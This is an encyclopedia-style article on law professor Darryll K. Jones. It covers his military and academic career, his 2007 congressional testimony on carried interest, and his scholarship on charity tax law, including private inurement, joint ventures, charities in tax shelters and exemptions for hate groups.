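# Darryll K. Jones: career and writing on tax and nonprofit law

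## Education, posts and field of work

Darryll K. Jones is an American law professor who writes on the taxation of charities. He teaches at the Florida A&M University (FAMU) College of Law in Orlando, co-edits the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog, and publishes his own newsletter on nonprofit and tax law. Readers outside the field are most likely to come across him through his commentary on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a charity and later moved its business into a for-profit company. He has written technical articles on what a charity may do with its money for nearly three decades, and has also written a body of work on the taxation of partnerships.

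### Florida, the Army and the move into teaching

Jones took all three of his degrees at the University of Florida: a bachelor's degree in psychology in 1983, a JD (the standard American law degree) in 1986, and later an LLM (a master's degree for lawyers) in taxation. FAMU's profile of him, the fullest account of his career, puts the year 1994 beside a student prize in constitutional law in its list of degrees. He would have won such a prize as a JD student in the 1980s, so 1994 is almost certainly the year of his LLM.

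Between the two law degrees, he spent five years in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch. He took its basic officer course in 1987 and earned parachutist and air assault badges. His earliest publications, a 1987 article on the insanity defense in military law and a 1988 piece in *The Army Lawyer* on car repossessions, date from this period.

He then worked as associate general counsel at the University of Florida and as general counsel at Columbia College Chicago. These jobs probably led him to tax and nonprofit law, since his clients were tax-exempt. In 1993 he wrote about the position of public Black colleges after *United States v. Fordice*, the Supreme Court's ruling on desegregating state universities, and in 1997 about the tax problems of academic health centers.

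The date of his move into teaching is uncertain. FAMU lists him at the University of Pittsburgh School of Law from 1993 to 2006, but the starting year is hard to believe. He served in the Army for five years from about 1987, which leaves little time before 1993 for his Florida LLM and two in-house jobs, one in Gainesville and one in Chicago, which FAMU places before he became a full-time scholar. An article in the *Florida Bar Journal* of June 1995 also weakly suggests that he was still in Florida. A start in the middle or late 1990s would fit better.

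The record is clearer for the end of Jones's time at Pittsburgh, where he was associate dean for academic affairs from 2003 to 2006 and Distinguished Faculty Scholar from 2003 to 2005. Much of his work on charities and their insiders dates from these years. In 2006 he became professor of law at Stetson University College of Law in Gulfport, Florida. He won its faculty research award in 2007 and its faculty service award for 2008–09.

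### Florida A&M

The law school Jones joined in 2009 had opened in 2002 and gained full accreditation from the American Bar Association (ABA) only in 2009, according to the ABA Journal's *Law school leader among four deans dismissed from Florida A&M*. FAMU gives two dates for his arrival, 4 January 2009 and July 2009. July is more likely, because Stetson honored him for service in the academic year 2008–09. The January date may be a copying error, since a later post of his ended on 4 January 2016.

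His first role was associate dean for research and faculty development. He advised untenured professors, built up research and teaching programs, and taught a course on partnership tax. He also helped steer the school through its first review after accreditation.

Jones then became associate dean for academic affairs, the post responsible for running a law school from day to day. He scheduled classes, oversaw the curriculum, applied the academic rules, supervised the registrar's office and the clinical staff, counseled students and hired practitioners to teach part-time. He also prepared the school's annual return to the ABA. FAMU dates this post from July 2011 in one place and from 2012 in another. His research deanship ended in July 2011, so the earlier date would leave no gap between the two posts, but the later date is also possible.

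Jones became interim dean on 1 July 2015, when LeRoy Pernell stepped down as dean. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education had reported the appointment in June in *Darryll K. Jones to Lead the College of Law at Florida A&M University* (2015). By his own description, he concentrated on repairing relations with faculty, students, alumni, the local bar and judges, and on securing promises of donations. He also sought the permanent job, and Griffin (2015), in *FAMU Law School Narrows Search for New Dean*, named him as one of three finalists from 28 applicants. The university chose Angela Felecia Epps, a professor at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock. *The New Dean of the Florida A&M University College of Law* (2015), in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, gives her starting date as 4 January 2016, which matches the end of his interim term.

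Jones's last administrative post was as temporary director of legal clinics and field placements, from July 2017 to December 2019. His task was to revive FAMU's declining clinical program, in which students handle real cases under supervision, with plans for a tax clinic and another for small businesses and nonprofits. He also had to set up a new field placement program, intended to quadruple the number of externships, at a time when the ABA had tightened its rules on practical training.

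Since then he has been a professor without an administrative title. He teaches federal income tax, partnership tax, the taxation of exempt organizations, and business organizations. The college changed deans again in 2026, when FAMU appointed Simone Marstiller, a former secretary of Florida's health care agency (*Simone Marstiller to Lead the Florida A&M University College of Law*, The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026). Jones's post appears not to have changed, since FAMU still lists him as professor of law.

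### Books, partnership tax and Congress

Jones co-wrote the casebook *The Tax Law of Charities and Other Exempt Organizations* (2021) with Willis, Brennen and Moran. Now in its fourth edition, it is for law and business school courses and is also a desk reference for people who run nonprofits. The Nonprofit Organizations Committee of the ABA's Business Law Section gave him the ABA's 2025 Outstanding Academic Award for teaching and scholarship in nonprofit law, as Miller (2025) reported in *FAMU College of Law Professor Darryll K. Jones Honored with National Recognition*.

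His other specialty is Subchapter K, the part of the tax code that governs partnerships. A partnership pays no income tax itself. Its income passes through to the partners and keeps its character, so a partnership's capital gain is also a capital gain for each partner. Jones wrote a textbook, *The Theory and Practice of Partnership Taxation*, and a monthly column called "K-Rations" for the magazine *Tax Notes*. Both specialties apply when a charity forms a partnership with investors. In a 2005 article on such ventures, he concluded that exemption should prevail when the aims of partnership tax law and charitable exemption conflict.

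Jones also testified in Congress about the partnership tax treatment of carried interest, before the Senate Finance Committee on 31 July 2007 and the House Ways and Means Committee on 6 September 2007. His written Senate statement is dated 11 July, the date of an earlier hearing, but the committee's record and a Stetson University notice, *Darryll Jones* (2007), both give 31 July. Carried interest is the share of profits, typically 20 percent, that managers of private equity, hedge and venture capital funds receive on top of an annual fee. Because the funds are partnerships, the managers' share of a long-term gain counted as capital gain and was taxed at 15 percent, while the top rate on wages was 35 percent.

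In his written statement to the Senate, *Testimony Concerning The Tax Treatment of Compensation Paid to Hedge, Private Equity* (2007), Jones defended the low rate on capital gains but argued that the reasons for it do not apply to fund managers. If someone buys property with $100 of taxed wages and sells it a year later for $106, after prices have risen by 6 percent, she is no richer but owes tax on $6. The tax also discourages her from moving her investment from manual typewriters to laptops.

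To the House he added the problem of "bunching". If property bought for $100 gains about $60 over several years, an owner taxed on the gain each year at 10 percent pays about $6. If the whole gain is taxed in the year of sale and pushes her into a 25 percent bracket, she pays $15. A capital gains rate of 15 percent reduces that to $9.

A manager who contributes only work is in none of these positions. Jones argued that nobody pays tax on the ability to earn, so a tax on the manager's profits is the first and only tax on them. He would let managers keep the lower rate on returns from investing their own, already taxed money.

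The industry's main reply was that the low rate rewards risk. Jones called this "novel and bizarre". A professional golfer may go home from a tournament with nothing, but still pays ordinary rates when he wins. Jones accepted tax subsidies, such as the research credit and tax-free combat pay, for risky work that the market would otherwise undersupply, but he saw no shortage of people willing to manage funds.

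Jones was blunter in person. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Carried Interest* (2007), he compared the tax break to the Abu Ghraib scandal, arguing that an ugly abuse can discredit a sound theory. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *Fair and Equitable Tax Policy for America's Working Families* (2009), the printed record of the September hearing, he compared an estimated revenue loss of $2 billion to $3 billion a year with the $7,500 it cost to equip one soldier with full body armor.

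Jones found the comparison with company founders harder to answer than the argument from risk. Bruce Rosenblum of the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, told the senators that the founder of a technology company may put in almost no capital and still pay the capital gains rate when selling the stock. Mary Kuusisto, who advised venture capital firms, made the same argument against Jones in *carry crossfire* (2007), a debate printed in PEI Manager. Jones conceded that a bill aimed only at fund managers covered too few people, and agreed that no equity received as pay, in a partnership or a corporation, should be taxed at the capital gains rate. That makes his position consistent, but commits him to a far broader change than the one before Congress. By December 2007 Charles Rangel, the chairman of the House committee, had set the rate increase aside for the time being. Jones returned to the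 subject in two law review articles in 2009.

Miller also mentions testimony to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, but gives no date or subject for it.

### The basic rules of charity tax law

A charity, or 501(c)(3) organization, is exempt from federal income tax under that section of the tax code because it serves charitable, educational or similar public purposes. A museum that takes in $200,000 more than it spends in a year normally owes no income tax on the surplus, though it would owe tax on the profits of a regular business unrelated to its purpose. Its donors can usually deduct their gifts.

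In return, the museum must obey the nondistribution constraint, which means it may earn profits but may not pay them out to owners or insiders. The trustees can put the $200,000 toward a new gallery or save it for a bad year, but they cannot divide it among themselves as shareholders would a dividend.

Private inurement is the prohibited flow of a charity's net earnings to insiders such as founders, directors and officers. It more often takes the form of an ordinary deal at the wrong price than a dividend, as when a museum rents a warehouse from its own director at twice the going rate. A charity may pay insiders fair rent or a reasonable salary, but any overpayment is inurement, and in principle even the smallest amount is prohibited.

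Private benefit is a more than incidental advantage that a charity gives to any private party, insider or not. Suppose a museum shows, season after season, only paintings that one local dealer has for sale. The dealer has no seat on the board and no say in its decisions, so there is no inurement, but the museum is promoting the dealer's sales and could lose its tax exemption. The café across the street also profits from the museum's visitors, but the law allows this because the advantage is an incidental result of running a museum.

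## Who may profit from a charity

From 2000 to 2007, Jones wrote about how much anyone may gain by dealing with a charity, a question that the ban on private inurement and the limit on private benefit leave open. He wrote first about the people who run charities, then about those who sell to them and those who invest alongside them.

### Insiders

Congress has banned private inurement in every version of the charity exemption since 1909. Westenberger (2014) recounts in *A Path to "Inure" Peace* that Senator Bacon, in that year's Senate debate, defended an exemption for organizations "in which no man receives a scintilla of individual profit". Jones (2000) took the title of *The Scintilla of Individual Profit* from that phrase and argued that the ban had since lost any fixed meaning.

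The case law supports Jones. In 1963 a federal court stripped a motorcycle club of its exemption because it had served its members refreshments. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the ban absolute. Yet it ruled against the Church of Scientology based on the "cumulative effect" of founder L. Ron Hubbard's royalties, so-called debt repayments and control over church assets, which suggests that the amount did matter.

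Jones thought this vagueness hurt the people charities serve by discouraging efficiency. For example, a clinic's directors might drop a bonus plan that would have shortened waiting times, because they cannot tell whether a bonus tied to the surplus counts as inurement. By Westenberger's account, Henry Hansmann, who named the nondistribution constraint, had earlier argued that the vague wording may have hindered the IRS in policing charities. Both could be right, since vague wording could deter careful boards from harmless deals and still let careless boards get away with bad ones.

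Jones wanted the IRS and the courts to interpret the ban solely according to its purpose. A charity differs from a business because the people behind it forgo individual profit, and the ban exists to preserve that difference. A fair salary would then not violate the ban, because an owner's profit is what remains after the business has paid its workers.

A later case involving Capital Gymnastics, a booster club, is a good test of the idea. The club charged families $600 to $1,400 a year toward their children's competitions. Parents could work off the charge by raising funds, and the club credited 93 percent of a $35,326 profit to the families who did so. The Tax Court considered the club's fundraising points "as good as dollars" and found substantial inurement in 2013. The outcome fits Jones's principle because these parents had not forgone the gain, though it looks harsh for a children's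 sports club.

Section 4958 made a clear definition more urgent. Until 1996 the IRS dealt with inurement mainly by revoking the charity's exemption, which punished the organization, and indirectly its beneficiaries, for what one officer had taken. Congress then added section 4958, which taxes the individuals involved in an excess benefit transaction, a deal in which an insider receives more from a charity than they give in return. Jones had written about the plan in *Tax Notes* in 1995. He argued that people who face a personal tax bill need to know what the rule forbids.

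Suppose a charity's president has held her job for five years, and the board renews her contract at $400,000 a year for work worth $250,000. The excess benefit for the year is $150,000, and section 4958 has these consequences:

| Who pays | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| President, initial tax | 25% of $150,000 | $37,500 |
| President, repayment to the charity | the excess, plus interest | $150,000 |
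| President, further tax if she does not repay in time | 200% of $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Directors who knowingly approved the deal | 10% of $150,000 | $15,000 |

If she repays promptly, she owes $37,500 plus interest on top of the money she gives back. If she does not, her tax bill rises to $337,500. The directors owe their $15,000 jointly, unless they had reasonable cause and did not act willfully. The law caps their tax at $20,000 per transaction, so it stops growing once the excess reaches $200,000. Directors with no stake in the deal can also protect themselves and the president in advance by comparing salaries elsewhere and recording their reasons. The IRS must then presume that the pay is reasonable unless it can show otherwise.

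The charity itself owes no tax under section 4958. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service published *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations*, whose options for Congress include taxing the organization and limiting some of the defenses. Dale (2024), in *Standards for Exemption*, would instead make the existing taxes almost always the only remedy and reserve revocation for rare cases, which would leave the inurement ban in law but with little effect.

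Jones had gone further in 2000. He argued that if nobody can give the ban a consistent meaning, lawmakers should ask whether exemption needs it, and perhaps discard it. The inquiry would help either way, since it would show whether the ban is essential to exemption or prevents a better theory of why charities deserve exemption.

The obvious objection is that charities may be exempt from tax precisely because they forgo profit. Rob Atkinson defended a theory of that kind in 1990, and Jones's own account of what makes a charity different comes close to it. By contrast, Malani and Posner argued in *The Case for For-Profit Charities* (2007) that Congress should extend charities' tax benefits to firms that distribute profits, because the prospect of profit might produce more and better charitable work. *For Profit Charity*, a reply in the same law review, welcomed incentive pay for charity managers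 but warned that a tax-exempt category of profit-making firms might be unworkable. The reply is more convincing on enforcement. Without the ban on distributing profits, the IRS would have to judge how charitable each firm's output is, which is harder than checking whether someone has taken the surplus.

Westenberger proposed a more modest reform, which would merge the inurement ban into the private benefit doctrine. He reasoned that every case of inurement is already a private benefit and that section 4958 is now the main check on insiders. But he would hold insiders to a higher standard, so the term "insider" would still need a definition.

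### Suppliers and other outsiders

"Nothing is free, not even charity," Jones wrote at the start of *Third-Party Profit-Taking in Tax Exemption Jurisprudence* (2007). A group that brings meals to elderly people must hire a driver who expects the going wage. It also rents space and buys food from firms that want to make money. Jones treated these profits as a condition of doing any charitable work, since a charity that refused to let others profit could not deliver its meals.

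Under Jones's argument, an outsider's profit is ordinary when the charity pays the market price for routine goods or services that it needs for its work. Nearly everything a charity buys meets these conditions. The harder cases are those in which the price is suspect or the outsider's gain looks more like the charity's purpose than a cost of its work.

In 1976, the IRS refused to treat an art gallery as a charity because it had the second problem. The gallery passed 90 percent of its sales proceeds to the artists whose work it showed. The IRS did not object to the price of any picture. Selling these artists' work was a major part of what the gallery did, so their income was not just an operating cost like rent or electricity.

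*United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* (1999) was a dispute about price and bargaining power. In 1984 the United Cancer Council was a charity close to bankruptcy, with an annual budget of $35,000. It signed a five-year exclusive contract with Watson & Hughey, a fundraising company, which advanced the money for a mail campaign. The company became co-owner of the resulting donor list, and the charity agreed never to sell or lease it. The campaign raised nearly $29 million. About $26.5 million went to fundraising costs and the company's pay, which left $2.3 million for cancer patients and research.

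The IRS revoked the charity's exemption back to 1984. It argued that the company had so much power over the charity that it was an insider, and the Tax Court agreed. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit reversed the decision, answering the IRS on several points:

- The IRS compared the company to a founder because it had advanced the start-up money. Posner replied that any small charity that wants to grow by mail must get the cash from somewhere, usually from a fundraiser.
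- The company received about 90 percent of the donations, but most of that may have covered printing and postage, and nobody had shown how much of it was profit.
- An exclusive contract did not amount to control. The company had taken a risk and wanted to stop a rival from collecting the rewards.
- The terms were one-sided because the charity was desperate, not because the company ran it.

Posner's reasoning about inurement is sound, since two strangers had bargained at arm's length, and it is close to Jones's view of suppliers. But a market price is a weak safeguard when the buyer is desperate. Posner also suggested that a board that wastes a charity's assets might confer a private benefit even on an outsider, and he sent the case back for the Tax Court to consider that question. The parties settled before it could.

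Westenberger considered how the question might have been decided. The charity had counted $12.2 million of its mailing costs as education because the letters contained advice on preventing cancer. About half of the money raised went to charitable ends if that sum is included, but less than 10 percent if it is not, in which case the charity probably fails. The outcome would have depended on whether a fundraising letter with health tips in it is mainly a health leaflet, which Westenberger doubted.

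In *First Bite and the Private Benefit Doctrine*, Jones (2001) argued that the IRS then made matters worse with a temporary regulation that gave newcomers a "first bite". Section 4958 does not apply to fixed payments under a person's first contract with a charity if that person was not an insider before signing it. If the same $400,000 salary went to a new president recruited from outside, whose work was also worth $250,000, neither she nor the directors would owe tax under section 4958 on the extra $150,000 while that contract ran. After *United Cancer Council*, the inurement ban is unlikely to apply either, because she was an outsider when she negotiated the contract.

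That leaves only the private benefit doctrine, which Jones considered too poorly stated to fill the gap. He predicted that aggressive charities would soon exploit it. The exemption from tax is reasonable in one respect, since a stranger has no influence over the board and either side can refuse the deal. But it assumes that the board bargains hard, which directors may not do when they are spending money that is not their own.

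Jones proposed to close the gap by restating the private benefit doctrine. The formal rule, in a Treasury regulation, requires a charity to serve a public rather than a private interest, which gives a board little help in judging a contract. Jones preferred the IRS's informal versions. In one, a 1978 memorandum, IRS lawyers asked whether the charity could achieve the public good without the private gain, and whether the gain was small compared with that good. A board can apply those questions to a particular deal. The extra $150,000 is hard to defend by that standard, because the charity could have gotten the same work for less.

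*American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989) is harder to fit into an argument about prices. The academy trained campaign workers who went on to work for Republican candidates. The Tax Court accepted that it was educating its students, but denied it an exemption because the benefit to the party and its candidates was more than incidental. The party had sold the academy nothing, so Jones's defense of suppliers does not apply. Yet a medical school also supplies hospitals with trained staff, and few people would say it should lose its exemption. The academy seems to have lost because the benefit went to one party, which had earlier run a similar program itself.

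Some scholars doubt that the doctrine has a firm basis in such cases. John Colombo pointed out in 2006 that the regulation's examples, such as a charity's shareholders, its creator and the creator's family, mostly describe insiders. He traced the separate rule for outsiders to the IRS's reading of that text over the previous thirty years. If the regulation covers only insiders, the IRS has no rule against generous contracts with outsiders, and Jones's restatement would need new legal authority as well as clearer wording.

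### Investors

An investor in a joint venture with a charity wants a share of the profits for as long as the business lasts. Since the venture is normally a partnership for tax purposes, the IRS treats the charity as carrying on the business itself. If the charity has put all its assets into the venture, its tax exemption depends on how the venture operates.

The standard case is a "whole hospital" joint venture, in which a nonprofit hospital transfers all its operations to a new company that it owns together with a for-profit chain. The IRS (1998) described two such deals in Revenue Ruling 98-15 and approved one of them. Jones later applied the "whole hospital" label to OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft.

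In the approved deal, each side received a share of the company proportional to its contribution. The nonprofit chose three of the five directors. The company's founding documents required it to promote the community's health even at the expense of profit, and an unrelated firm managed the hospital on reasonable terms. *Whole Hospital Joint Ventures*, a commentary on the ruling, adds that the charity's directors should not work at the hospital or do business with it.

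In the rejected deal, each side chose three of the six directors, and nothing in the documents put charity ahead of profit. A subsidiary of the for-profit partner managed the hospital and could renew its own contract. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) reported that the nonprofit had also agreed in advance to accept two former employees of its partner as chief executive and chief financial officer. The firm reduced the ruling to a two-part test: the charity must receive an interest worth what it contributed and keep enough control to make the venture serve charitable purposes.

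The even split matters because a charity with half the votes can block a proposal but cannot pass one alone. It could stop its partner from closing the emergency room, for example, but could not open a free clinic if the partner objected.

The test came before the Tax Court in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999). A nonprofit health system in California had formed a subsidiary whose only activity was its partnership with a for-profit company in a surgery center. The two sides had equal votes, an affiliate of the company held a long management contract, and the partnership agreement did not put charitable aims first. The court denied the subsidiary an exemption because it had given up effective control to private parties, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2001.

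The court did not reject every equal partnership. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *IRS Wins Redlands Case* (1999) that a 50-50 venture might be acceptable if the charity kept substantial powers of its own, such as the power to start charitable programs. The IRS had also left open what happens when a venture is only a small part of a charity's work, and whether the charity owes tax on its share of the income.

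Jones responded with "Private Benefit and the Unanswered Questions from Redlands" (2000), which appears in FAMU's list of his publications. The title places the difficulty in the private benefit doctrine, and the case supports that view. An investor may pay a fair price for its share and still receive a forbidden benefit, because it controls the business. Applying the doctrine therefore requires valuing control as well as money, and neither the court nor the IRS explained how to do so. In *First Bite*, Jones referred to a restatement of the doctrine that he had proposed earlier, probably in this article.

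Later authorities answered the question about votes, mostly in favor of charities. In 2003 the Fifth Circuit sent to trial the question of who controlled a partnership between St. David's, a Texas hospital system, and the chain HCA. The partners chose equal numbers of directors, but St. David's could dissolve the partnership if it stopped serving the community. A jury found for St. David's in 2004.

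That May, the IRS issued Revenue Ruling 2004-51, on a university that ran teacher-training seminars with a video company. Each owned half of the venture and chose half of its directors, but the university alone decided the curriculum and the instructors. The IRS let the university keep its exemption and did not tax its share of the income as unrelated business income. Mondaq's *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support* called this the first time the IRS had explicitly recognized that a charity does not always need a majority of votes. CAPLAW (2004) stressed that the ruling was limited to a venture that was not a substantial part of the university's activities.

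Jones (2005) argued in *Special Allocations and Preferential Distributions in Joint Ventures* that the charity must act as the only general partner and run the business, while the investor stays passive, like a limited partner. This rule suits a hospital that has put everything into a venture, but it is stricter than what the IRS had just required of the university.

Jones then considered a problem that the control test creates. Investors without control take on more risk, so they normally demand terms such as a preferred return, which pays them first. Jones thought it unrealistic to expect them to invest without such terms. But these terms protect the investor at the charity's expense, which seems to conflict with the charity's duty to put its mission first.

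Suppose a charity and an investor each put $5 million into a clinic, and the investor has a preferred return of 8 percent. The investor takes the first $400,000 of each year's profit, the charity takes the next $400,000, and they split the rest equally. If the clinic earns $800,000, each receives $400,000. If the charity then uses its control of the clinic to treat more patients free, and profit falls to $400,000, the investor still receives $400,000 and the charity receives nothing. The charity bears the whole $400,000 reduction, whereas under an equal split each would have given up $200,000.

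Jones put tax exemption first, but he would let charities use the flexible tools of partnership tax as far as exemption allows, so they need not refuse all such terms. By that standard, a modest fixed return for real risk should be easier to defend than one so large that the charity can no longer afford to put its patients first.

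## When a charity should lose its exemption

Jones accepted that suppliers and investors may profit from a charity, within limits, but he wanted the government to be stricter on two other subjects. In 2001 he argued that a charity should lose its exemption if it knowingly helps someone else avoid tax, and in the 2020s he argued that hate groups should not be exempt.

### Charities in tax shelters

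*When Charity Aids Tax Shelters* (Jones, 2001) defines a tax shelter as a deal that gives a taxpayer the appearance, but not the substance, of a status or action that the tax code rewards. A shelter can also hide the taxpayer's real status, such as being a borrower. The usual sign is that the deal makes little economic sense without the tax savings.

His main example is the sale of a lumber mill by Clay and Dorothy Brown, which reached the Supreme Court in 1965 as *Commissioner v. Brown*. The Browns had no wish to sell until a cancer research charity approached them with a plan its chairman had worked out:

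1. The charity bought all the stock of the Browns' company and liquidated it, which left the charity owning the mill directly. It sold some of the assets to make a small down payment.
2. It promised the rest of the price over ten years, without interest, and gave the Browns a mortgage on the mill.
3. It leased the mill to a new company, which kept the same building and staff and let the sellers go on managing the business.
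4. The new company paid 80 percent of its profits to the charity as rent, and the charity passed 90 percent of the rent to the Browns.

Suppose the mill earns $100,000 a year and the corporate tax rate is 50 percent. The new company deducts its $80,000 rent, and the charity owes no tax on that rent, so the Browns receive $72,000 and the charity keeps $8,000. A taxable buyer would owe $40,000 in tax on the same $80,000. It could pay the Browns only $40,000 a year and would need almost twice as long to pay the same price. The exemption therefore saves $40,000 a year in tax, of which $32,000 goes toward paying the Browns sooner and $8,000 goes to the charity. After ten years the charity also owns the mill, without having spent any of its own money on it.

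The government argued that the Browns were paying the low capital gains rate on what was really business profit, and it lost. Jones thought the government had misunderstood the harm. The Browns could have paid the same rate by selling to a taxable buyer, so the real loss was the uncollected corporate tax on the profits that paid for the mill. Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, had asked why the government did not challenge the charity's exemption instead, and Jones took up that question.

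Jones began from three assumptions. The first was that informed people can tell a tax shelter from a legitimate deal, even without an agreed definition. The second was that shelters always do harm, because they cost the government revenue and encourage other taxpayers to copy them. The third was that charitable exemption never harms the tax system. Economists commonly define income as what someone consumes plus what they add to their wealth, and Jones reasoned that a charity neither consumes nor builds wealth for itself, since it holds everything for the public. A charity that joins a shelter makes the third assumption false, and so weakens the case for exempting every other charity.

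The assumption about exemption is the most doubtful. Jones acknowledged that the tax scholars Surrey and McDaniel counted exemption as government spending, partly because some charities, especially hospitals, operate like ordinary businesses. But his argument can hold without that assumption. Even if exemption has a cost, Congress accepted that cost to support charitable work, not to help the owners of a lumber mill.

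Jones compared the government's approach to tax shelters with a drug war that pursues buyers and ignores producers. The buyers are the companies that use shelters, and the producers are the charities and other untaxed parties that make them possible. American law can't reach some of these parties, such as foreign investors, but it can reach charities. The comparison is a little unfair to charities, since the advisers who design and sell shelters look more like the producers, and the tax code already penalized those advisers. Still, Jones was right that the charity in *Brown* had proposed the deal and suffered no consequence.

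Congress usually responded to such deals by extending the unrelated business income tax, which applies the ordinary corporate rate. Jones thought this only restored the status quo. If the charity had to pay 50 percent on its $80,000 rent, the Treasury would collect the missing $40,000 and the plan would stop working. But the charity had risked no money of its own, so it would be no worse off than before it met the Browns and could look for another tax shelter.

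The University Hill Foundation did much the same. In 1950 Congress taxed some leases of this kind but left out those of five years or less, and the foundation switched to short leases. It took part in 24 such sales over 14 years, which cost the Treasury more than $10 million and brought charity about $2 million. Those figures are a good answer to the defense that shelters pay for good works, since the government could have given the foundation's causes the same $2 million directly and kept the other $8 million.

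### Knowing participation and section 4965

Jones argued that existing doctrine already allowed the IRS to revoke a charity's exemption for taking part in a tax shelter. His first ground was the private benefit doctrine. Raising money is not in itself a charitable activity, so a shelter produces no public good to set against the partner's tax savings. This argument depends on judging the shelter alone, as IRS lawyers did in a 1991 memorandum. If a court instead weighed the savings against everything a large university does in a year, the university would almost always win. Jones admitted that *American Campaign Academy* contains language favoring this broader comparison.

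His other ground was the public policy doctrine, which comes from *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). The university banned interracial dating and marriage, and the Supreme Court held that an organization acting against established public policy cannot be a tax-exempt charity. The dispute over segregated schools began in 1969, when Black families in Mississippi sued to stop the IRS from exempting private schools that excluded Black students. The Congressional Research Service's *The Public Policy Doctrine and 501(c)(3) Organizations* notes that courts and the IRS have rarely used the doctrine outside racial discrimination in education.

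Jones read the public policy doctrine as requiring a policy that is virtually indisputable, with some sign of it from Congress. He found that sign in committee reports that condemned charities for "selling" their exemption. But Congress responded to those sales with a tax in 1950, and according to the Senate report, the tax was not intended to affect any organization's exempt status. That makes it hard to call revocation an established policy. Private benefit is the stronger ground for revocation, though Jones thought it best for Congress to declare the policy itself.

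Jones would have punished only charities that knew they were taking part in a tax shelter, and many do not know. In one shelter, a company and a charity each put $1,000 into a real estate investment trust, a fund that can deduct the dividends it pays. The charity receives unusually high dividends for some years and then almost none, which may look to it like nothing more than a good investment. In substance, it has made a loan and been repaid with interest, but the trust deducts the whole repayment as dividends, which an ordinary borrower could not do.

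Jones proposed that before a large deal, a charity should ask its partner whether the tax-shelter disclosure rules applied. If the partner said no, the charity would be safe even if the answer proved false. If the partner said yes, the charity could still go ahead with a deal that served its mission, and the IRS would need clear and convincing evidence to punish it. A charity that did not ask would have to prove its good faith. For passive investments, which only raise money, the charity would have to ask and could not go ahead if the partner said yes.

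He tested the plan against a scheme in which investors buy medical equipment for $40,000 at bankruptcy auctions, hold it for a year and a day, then give it to a hospital and deduct a claimed value of $1.5 million. The hospital could accept the gift even if it knew of the scheme, because Congress wants people to give to hospitals. If the duty to ask began at $1 million, the investors could avoid it by giving $750,000 of equipment to each of two hospitals. Jones conceded that the threshold would need to be set carefully.

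In 2006 Congress enacted section 4965, which taxes charities and other exempt organizations that take part in certain shelters. It shares his interest in knowledge and disclosure but chooses a different penalty:

| | Jones's proposal | Section 4965 and related rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deals covered | Any deal that meets a broad definition of a shelter | Deals on an IRS list, and some sold with secrecy terms or fee refunds |
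| Disclosure | The charity asks its partner | The taxable partner must tell the charity |
| Charity that did not know | No loss of exemption if it asked | Corporate-rate tax, now 21%, on net income from the deal or 75% of proceeds, whichever is greater |
| Charity that knew | Loss of exemption for the year | Tax equal to net income from the deal or 75% of proceeds, whichever is greater |
| Managers who knowingly approved | No separate penalty | $20,000 for each approval |

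Suppose a university earns a $100,000 fee, with no expenses, for joining a listed tax shelter. Under section 4965, it owes $21,000 if it had no reason to know the deal was a listed shelter, and $100,000 if it knew. Under Jones's plan, it would owe nothing in the first case. If it knew, it would lose its exemption for the whole year, which would cost it about $10.5 million if it had a taxable surplus of $50 million. It would also have to reapply for exemption, and another violation could end its exemption permanently.

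The penalty in section 4965 is more proportionate than revocation, which would hurt students and patients because of one bad deal. Congress had adopted section 4958 to address the same problem. But taking the whole $100,000 leaves the university no worse off than before the deal, which was Jones's complaint about the earlier taxes. The personal penalty on managers may be the better deterrent. Congress also relied on a list of known shelters, an approach Jones had criticized because planners can always design a deal that is not yet on it.

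FAMU's profile of Jones mentions a congressional response to the article. The disclosure rule resembles his, but that is weak evidence of influence, since the Clinton administration had proposed taxing charities on their income from tax shelters before he wrote.

### Hate groups

The 2001 article applied the public policy doctrine to something charities do. The doctrine is harder to apply to hate groups because their main activity is speech. Jones (2024), in *Stochastic Terrorism, Speech Incantations, and Federal Tax Exemption*, described them as "stochastic terrorists" who dehumanize a group of people in the hope that some listener, whom nobody can identify in advance, will attack. The law protects the speech because it contains no direct incitement, and holds only the attacker responsible. Jones assumed that such groups always want their targets dead. He concluded that the government must,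 not just may, deny them exemption, whether or not an attack follows.

Jones (2023) set out the reasoning in a short companion essay, *Who Has Standing to Challenge Tax Exemption for Hate Groups?* Its first premise is that tax exemption is a subsidy. Nobody has a right to an exemption, but the government must obey the Constitution when it grants one, and could not exempt only men or only Christian churches.

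This fits badly with the shelter article, in which Jones had argued that a charity has no income to tax. If that is true, exemption gives the charity nothing. The premise is easier to defend if it rests on the deduction for donors. If someone gives a hate group $1,000 and deducts the gift at a rate of 24 percent, the Treasury collects $240 less from that donor.

Jones's next premise is that the government may not subsidize unequal protection. He could point to *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), in which the Supreme Court stopped Mississippi from lending free textbooks to private schools that discriminated by race. He reasoned that exempting a hate group likewise makes every taxpayer contribute to the unequal treatment of the people it targets.

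Jones's argument is weakest where it treats hatred itself as unequal protection once public money supports it. *Norwood* does not go that far. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, and the Mississippi schools in that case were turning children away with a government's help. A group that only publishes racist pamphlets has not refused anyone a school place or a job. Dorf on Law's *Wait, Can He Actually Do That?* (2025) makes the same distinction between conduct and opinion in *Bob Jones*, where the university lost its exemption because it discriminated, regardless of its opinions.

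Jones's last premise is that denying a hate group an exemption doesn't restrict its speech, because the group can still publish whatever it likes at its own expense. Granting the exemption, he argued, always involves the government in the group's hatred. He concluded that only granting an exemption necessarily violates the Constitution.

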